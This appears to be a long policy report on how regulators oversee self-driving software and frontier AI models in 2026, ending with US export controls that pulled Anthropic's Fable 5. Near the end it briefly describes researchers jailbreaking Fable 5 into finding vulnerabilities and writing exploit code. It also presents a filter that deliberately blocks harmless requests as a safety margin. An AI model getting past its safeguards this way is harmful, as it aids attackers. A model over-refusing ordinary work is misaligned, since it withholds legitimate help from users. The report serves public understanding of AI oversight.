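NHTSA cannot tell from twenty crashes among two million cars whether the update failed. It would need to compare the crash rate per mile before and after the update, but it lacks the data to do so reliably. Tesla's cars mostly alert the company to a crash only when airbags or similar devices fire, which happens in about 18% of the crashes that police record. Tesla receives no data from some serious crashes, for example because the impact breaks the antenna. NHTSA instead relied heavily on studying individual crashes, which can show that a driver was inattentive but not how often the system prevents a crash.

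### The investigations still open

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's more advanced system, which also drives on city streets. Despite its name, FSD is still Level 2. The table lists the main 2026 federal inquiries into Tesla's driving software and the latest known step in each.

| Subject | Opened | Vehicles | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD in sun glare, fog and dust | October 2024 | 3,203,754 | Engineering analysis since March 2026; NHTSA requested more data in July |
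| FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side | October 2025 | 2.9 million | NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its questions |
| Smart Summon, which moves a parked car by phone | January 2025 | 2.59 million | Closed in April 2026 after software updates |
| Cybercab certification | September 2026 | About 1,000 | Audit opened |
| Robotaxis speeding in school zones | October 2026 | About 1,000 | NHTSA is deciding whether to grant a petition for an investigation |

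The visibility inquiry is the most advanced. It began after four crashes and covered 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA suspects that the system fails to detect when poor visibility impairs its cameras and so does not warn the driver in time. By 2026 the agency was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal.

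In July NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, reproduced in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked which conditions the system cannot recognise, how far the cameras can detect an object in fog, and how long the system takes to alert the driver after spotting a problem. It also requested the emails and test records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", since Tesla had switched to cameras alone in 2021. An approval regulator would want answers to questions like these before the first sale, but NHTSA was still asking them 21 months into its investigation, about software in more than three million cars.

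The inquiry into traffic violations was based on 62 complaints by December 2025, up from 58 two months earlier (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, Associated Press). In response to such complaints, Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to stay ready to intervene.

Outsiders can check little of this. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility inquiry were either fully redacted or were Tesla's requests for redaction. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three further fatal crashes using federal filings that were also partly redacted. The filings list the systems as engaged, which does not establish that they caused the crashes.

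### Approval before sale in Europe and at the UN

In the European Union, a new car model needs type approval before it goes on sale. The maker applies to the authority of one member state, which has a sample vehicle tested against the technical rules and checks that the factory can keep producing cars that match the sample. An approval from one member state is valid in all the others. The EU's main type-approval regulation, 2018/858, incorporates technical rules that countries agree at the UN under a 1958 treaty (European Commission, 2025). Under UN rules, a maker must also get the approval extended before it sends out a software update that affects an approved function.

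Type approval has its own weaknesses. Manufacturers pay the specialist testing firms that do much of the work, which creates a conflict of interest similar to the one among Boeing's delegated staff. Testing a sample can also give misleading results. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. European authorities and the US Environmental Protection Agency, which does approve engines for emissions before sale, had approved the cars. Researchers measuring exhaust on ordinary roads found the discrepancy, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. The EU later adopted Regulation 2018/858, which added checks on cars already in use and let the Commission fine manufacturers.

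The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules were not yet in force in December. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected them to take effect in about a month, but under the formal treaty notice (United Nations, 2026) the earliest date is the end of January 2027. The UN circulated the draft, provisionally numbered Regulation 185, on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

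The forum held two votes on the same technical content, according to the AFP report in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Parties to the 1958 treaty will recognise each other's approvals, so a driverless car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada are not parties to that treaty and voted under a 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. A country can apply the 1998 version through self-certification, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a software supplier's guide to the rules. The US vote in favour therefore does not commit the country to approving cars before sale.

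Under the new rules, the maker has to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The maker needs an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It must also use credible simulations and keep reporting on how the cars perform in service. The rules depend on these elements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the forum's session reports, collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The approving authority therefore has to use a good deal of judgement, and two authorities might assess the same safety case differently. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning and cautioned against treating them as definitive validation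 of the technology. The rules do not cover driver assistance, so they would not apply to the supervised version of FSD.

### Britain's legally responsible company

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation as well as type approval. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a human watching it. The safety standard is that of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

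Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the maker or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The entity must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. If no one is in the driver's seat, a licensed operator takes on duties such as responding to breakdowns.

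The authority can fine the entity, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is then killed or seriously injured. Cruise's omissions would fit that offence well. In Tesla's recall report, by contrast, the driver is the operator at all times, including while the software steers.

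Nobody has tested the full British scheme yet. The government planned to launch it in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

A regulator that wants to approve driving software in advance has to decide what evidence is enough. The obvious evidence is test driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much test driving a regulator would need.

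They started from the American death rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless car causes deaths at exactly that rate, which we can call r, and that each mile carries the same small risk. The probability of driving n miles without a single death is then approximately e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than r, the tester needs a deathless run so long that a car with rate r would manage it only 5% of the time:

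e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If one death occurs along the way, the same method requires about 435 million miles in total. Driving 275 million miles without a death only supports the claim that the car is no worse than a human driver, and showing that it is safer would take far longer.

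| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no worse than human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The car's death rate to within 20%, if it is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate better than human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (with an 80% chance that the test detects this) | 11 billion | 500 years |

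A larger fleet shortens the wait for evidence but puts more unproven cars on the road. The 2,500 vehicles that Zoox may deploy in a year would cover 275 million miles in about 18 months if each drove 200 miles a day. The evidence meant to justify the release would therefore come from a large commercial service that was already running.

Cruise's recall shows the same problem with a specific fault. The company estimated that, before the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had driven about 5 million miles by the time of the crash. At those rates, a test of that length had a 5% to 39% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

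The formula also assumes that the car stays the same during the test. A maker that changes its software every few weeks can never finish the test unless it can argue that results from the old version apply to the new one. The test miles must resemble the conditions that customers will meet, because a hundred million miles on dry motorways in Arizona provide little evidence of how the car will drive in fog.

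Testing is still useful despite this calculation. Crashes without deaths are much more common, so a regulator can compare injury rates after a few million miles and can quickly rule out a really bad system. Engineers can repeat rare situations in simulation and on test tracks, though someone then has to show that the simulation matches the road. This is why the UN rules combine several kinds of evidence with monitoring after release. In general, the number of failure-free trials needed to show that a product meets an acceptable failure rate is about three divided by that rate. An AI developer would need roughly three million conversations without a harmful answer to show that its model gives one in no more than one in a million conversations. This result would apply only to conversations like those in the test, and someone trying to misuse the model will look for other kinds.

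### What a recall can fix

If testing cannot settle the matter beforehand, regulators have to rely more on correction afterwards, which software has made much easier. A maker can send the same fix to millions of cars within weeks, or switch off a feature while it looks for the cause of a problem. This worked well in the Smart Summon inquiry. Teslas had bumped into parked cars, gates and garage doors at low speed, but nobody was hurt, and Tesla improved the software through a series of updates. NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 but kept the right to reopen it, as CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports. Prior approval would probably have delayed the feature for little benefit.

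Fixing faults after release works less well when the first failures are severe. NHTSA investigated Autopilot for 28 months before the recall, and crashes continued during that time. Remote updates did not shorten this period, because NHTSA spent it collecting evidence and settling what counted as a defect. A maker can update a car overnight, but NHTSA must first persuade it to do so or win a legal argument.

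The carmaker also designs the remedy for a defect. NHTSA can judge the remedy inadequate, as it suspected with Autopilot, but that takes another investigation, during which the company may change the software several more times. Part of the fault may also lie outside the software, because drivers who have learned over years that the car usually drives safely without their help will not become attentive just because a warning is larger.

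Remote updates also carry a risk that mechanical repairs do not, because one mistake can reach the whole fleet before anyone notices. Makers can limit this risk by sending an update to a few thousand cars first and watching the results. In the United States, the maker normally decides whether to do this and how long to wait before updating the rest.

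## Who has the final say over an AI release under current law?

Aviation and car regulators already control some AI because they control the products that contain it. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft because of a neural network in its cockpit, and NHTSA can press for a recall because of a car's driving software. Their authority covers aircraft and cars, so it does not extend to a frontier model released on its own.

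### Where a sector regulator's power ends

Suppose an avionics company built a language model from OpenAI into a device that briefs pilots. The FAA could reject the device, limit it to minor tasks or require more tests from the avionics company, but it could not order OpenAI to withhold the same model from programmers and students. The FDA's authority is similarly limited. It generally treats software as a medical device when the maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, so a general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms mostly falls outside its authority. The harms people worry about most from frontier models, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, can occur without involving a regulated product.

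The EU's AI Act separates an AI system, such as a tool for sorting job applications, from the general-purpose model it may run on. Once the Act's duties on high-risk systems apply, a national authority can order a provider to correct faults such as missing documentation. If the provider does not, the authority can restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system, according to the European Commission's *Article 83*. The European Commission supervises the general-purpose models. The Act leaves aircraft and cars mostly to their own product laws.

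Consumer protection law applies more directly to developers. In October 2026 New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk to children, and a chatbot that violates the ban could be shut down, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Eight states sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that its chatbot had harmed children and deceived adults. But these laws concern how chatbots behave toward users, so a government needs a law that covers models to control the release of the model itself. A developer that closed its companion chatbot could still sell the underlying model to businesses through an API.

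### The US executive order of June 2026

The main federal measure on frontier models is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which provides for voluntary government review before release. The White House had postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the proposed review window from 90 days to 30, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the US law firm Taft.

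The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the NSA uses the benchmark to decide, after consulting other officials, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask for this decision while a model is in development. Covered models qualify for up to 30 days of government access and the joint choice of trusted partners. This should let operators of critical infrastructure fix weaknesses in their systems before the model is released more widely.

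All of this is voluntary. A developer can skip the review, or take part and then release the model whatever the NSA finds, and the order doesn't penalise either choice. It does tell the Attorney General to prioritise prosecutions, but only of people who use AI to break into computers. The order also creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not use it to sue if a review ran past 30 days.

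In the White House's text of the order, section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, limits only what section 3 authorises. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies hold under other laws, including export control, which the government used against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

The benchmark also covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the threshold, because the criteria are classified. The firm adds that foreign developers may hesitate to submit their models to an American intelligence agency.

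The administration finished the framework by early August but has not published it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results, or even disclose that it took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders still could not tell what standard Astra had been measured against.

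Critics disagree about how much this secrecy matters. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. But she objects that without published thresholds, deadlines and outcomes, the result depends on officials' discretion and on a company's relationship with them. She points to export controls, under which the government has long published the encryption strengths and hardware speeds that trigger the rules while keeping its assessment methods classified. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* thinks there is not much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He thinks the review mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it has good reason to keep private. This argument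 doesn't undermine De Mooy's proposal, because companies could tell from a public threshold when to come forward without the government revealing what it learns from the tests.

A voluntary scheme can still constrain developers. Ropes & Gray expect that if most large developers take part, others could start to judge developers by whether they participate, and a company that stayed out might face informal pressure. That pressure could delay a release, but the developer would still have the legal right to go ahead.

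### California's SB 53

California was the first state to pass a law on frontier AI safety. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 does not include SB 1047's proposed ban on developers releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm.

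The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

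AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. But developers can publish the report at the same time as the model, so the state has no guaranteed time to read it before the public gets access. Even if the state does read it first, it has no power to object to the release.

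SB 53 has more force through the developer's own rules, because it makes once-voluntary promises enforceable. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier safety framework that describes how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. If a company's framework ruled out releasing a model above a certain capability without a particular safeguard, and the company released one anyway, the state's Attorney General could sue.

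The company chooses what to promise, though, and can change those promises later. After a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could apparently loosen its rules, release a model under the looser rules and publish the change a few weeks later, provided it did not mislead the public about its compliance in the meantime.

After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer could have no duty to report the theft of even its most dangerous model under this heading until somebody was hurt.

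SB 53 does not let the state halt a release or order a company to withdraw a model. The largest penalty under the law is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

### What survived of New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. Under the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model whose release posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to implement appropriate safeguards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). By then, the ban would probably be removed, but the law firm DLA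 Piper (2025) was unsure whether the duty to implement safeguards would survive.

Governor Hochul signed the amended version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the law no longer prohibits unsafe deployment. The amendments also removed a yearly independent audit and whistleblower protections. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Most of what remains follows California's SB 53, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

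From 1 January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, according to the bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It does not have to describe what the model can do or how the developer tested it. The requirement resembles a licence, but the Act gives officials no power to refuse a filing because they think the model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

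New York's regulators may nevertheless learn more than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the Act and can make rules requiring further reports. The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These reviews could reveal that a company is not following its own framework. The Attorney General, who would bring any resulting case, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both state laws remain vulnerable because the White House has urged Congress to override state AI legislation.

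### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The AI Act gives the European Commission broader powers than any American authority has under the laws above, but the Commission can use most of them only after a developer has decided to release a model. The rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Since 2 August 2025, providers' duties have included keeping technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

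Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires the provider to wait for the Commission's consent before launch.

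Part of the Act can also apply to use inside the company. A provider that builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service may count as having placed the model on the market. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough to establish whether the provider is complying, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

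In response to the results, the Commission "may request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can request new safeguards only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Providers also have procedural rights borrowed from EU product law, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, which normally give them at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, except in urgent cases.

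*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, allows the Commission to fine a company that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. Few companies would treat such a request as optional, but these articles do not give the Commission a way to switch off a model itself. A developer willing to risk the fine could therefore keep its model available, at least for a time. If the weights were already public, even a cooperative developer could not recall the copies.

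There appears to be no publicly known case of the Commission using Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model. As of December 2026, the Commission had held this power for only four months, and a company might change its plans during a structured dialogue without the change becoming public.

### What the EU Code of Practice leaves to developers

The AI Act describes the duties on systemic risk in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets them out in more detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign, including Meta, which refused, have to show compliance in another way.

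Signatories must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release the model. In the report, they explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

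The company decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas in aviation the regulator does. The Code requires the company to define risk tiers, measure the model against them and hold it back if the risk is too high by the company's own criteria. California's arrangement is similar, but the EU regulator can challenge the company's reasoning and impose much larger fines.

### Voluntary testing in Britain

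The UK has a government body with the expertise to test frontier models but no law requiring developers to submit them. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and how easily users can get around a model's safeguards. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release.

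Developers have some reason to cooperate with the institute, because government specialists can draw on security knowledge that a company lacks, and a weakness found before launch is cheaper to fix than one that criminals find later. But the institute is not a regulator, so it can't demand a model, delay a release or fine a company that ignores its findings. The developer decides how much access to give it and for how long. Other British laws, such as those on data protection and online safety, still apply to services that use a model.

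### China's registration of public AI services

China requires clearance before release. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to complete a security assessment and a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most chatbots open to the Chinese public.

The provider applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. It submits its security assessment with information about its training data, the keywords it blocks and the questions it used for testing. Officials can try the model themselves before the national regulator decides. By the end of 2024 the CAC had cleared 302 services. An app that only connects to a model already cleared goes through a simpler local registration.

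The assessment mostly concerns the model's responses to users. A technical document from February 2024, since reissued as a national standard, lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of others' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

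The document also sets pass marks. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and when assessors draw 1,000 at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. It can refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions, which stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that avoids every difficult subject.

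A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass the main test in China's review. The test may catch a chatbot that regularly produces banned political content, but it provides little evidence about rare failures with severe consequences. The 2024 document tells providers to watch for models that could write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons, but sets no pass mark for those dangers. Chinese officials can stop a release that the American government could not, but a model that passes their review may still be dangerous in the ways the NSA's benchmark is meant to detect.

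The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Internal deployment therefore needs no filing, and the rules do not clearly cover a company that only publishes model weights. Once a service is running, the authorities can order corrections or suspend it. Other laws set the fines, which depend on the offence. For serious misuse of personal data, they can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

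### Where developers hold the final decision

The table covers laws and standing arrangements for frontier models, and leaves out general criminal and consumer law.

| | Needed before release | Who can refuse | What authorities can order afterwards | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nothing; voluntary cyber review of up to 30 days | Nobody under the executive order | Nothing under the order; export controls can cut off foreign users | None under the order |
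| California | Safety framework and a transparency report, due by the moment of release | Nobody | No halt or withdrawal | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and a fee | Nobody on safety grounds | No halt or withdrawal | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| European Union | Documentation; for systemic-risk models, also notification, testing and risk reduction | Nobody | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
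| United Kingdom | Nothing; voluntary testing | Nobody | Nothing specific to frontier models | None specific to frontier models |
| China, public services | Security assessment and filing | CAC | Correction or suspension | Depends on the law broken; up to 5% of turnover for personal data offences |

Developers have the final say over a model's first release in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. A company that has met its testing and paperwork duties can launch when it chooses, even if officials who have seen the model would prefer that it wait. The US government can use export controls to restrict a release, but only for foreign users. In the EU, a developer may have to withdraw a model after launch if the Commission objects. Only China requires companies to get a regulator's clearance before launch, and the requirement covers only services offered to the public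 there.

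## What happened when the US government intervened in AI releases in 2026?

American law gives no federal agency the power to block the release of a new AI model, yet in June 2026 the government forced one frontier model off the market worldwide and delayed another. Both models were unusually good at finding flaws in software. Officials had worried about this ability since April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and let only a few organisations use it.

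### Fable 5's three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had filters meant to block help with hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

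US officials helped Anthropic test the new safeguards before the government acted against the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attempts to break the safeguards by US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses at once.

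On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report based on accounts from anonymous officials, describes a 24-hour effort to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House cyber director Sean Cairncross took part in tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

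After persuasion failed, Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models. Quartz (2026) reported a notice period of roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

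### The disputed weakness

The directive cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the concern. Two days later, a senior official blamed Anthropic's conduct as well as its model, saying the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerability had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business).

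Anthropic published a fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on 30 June. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models.

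Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. This gave it a safety margin, because someone who got past the filters might still reach nothing dangerous. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had reached only material within that margin. It also warned that if regulators treated every narrow bypass as grounds for a recall, no developer could release a frontier model.

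Anthropic chose these tests and had a lot of money at stake, so its claims aren't conclusive. But the government has published no evidence against them, and some outsiders sided with the company. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the action, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Officials could still have worried that a bypass found within two days of the launch would soon lead to worse ones. If so, they were acting on a guess about future jailbreaks, which Anthropic's comparison with older models doesn't address.

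### How Anthropic got its models back

The administration presented the ban as temporary. According to InfoQ (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable would return as soon as possible. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because Anthropic knew who was using it. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

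By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the new safeguards and the old ones that had prompted the ban. According to Anthropic, they considered both extraordinarily strong.

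Anthropic also gave four undertakings:

- Government partners will get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

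The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the US government dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Under the June executive order, the government could only invite developers to offer early access, but after 18 days of export controls, Anthropic had promised to provide it. Part of this agreement continued earlier cooperation.

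Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon technique would score very low on added capability. A source told Axios that an agreed scale might have averted the export controls (*Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*).

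### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Fable 5 was still offline when officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

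On 26 June, OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 unnamed customers. Other companies could not apply. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names and received feedback on them. OpenAI had concluded that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, stayed below the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's own safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and parts of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

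OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives uncertainty about such tests as one reason for a phased release, but also makes clear that the company did not want the government's role to become permanent. OpenAI argued that restricted access keeps the best tools from network defenders and others. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but he wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as CNA reported.

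CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay made the model safer.

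OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government, but a White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release, and the White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision. A week earlier, however, Lutnick had written of working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The difference is partly legal, since Anthropic needed the Commerce Department to lift an order and OpenAI was not under one. But OpenAI had kept its model from the public at the government's request, so the lack of a formal permission made little difference to customers waiting for access.

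### The review framework in practice

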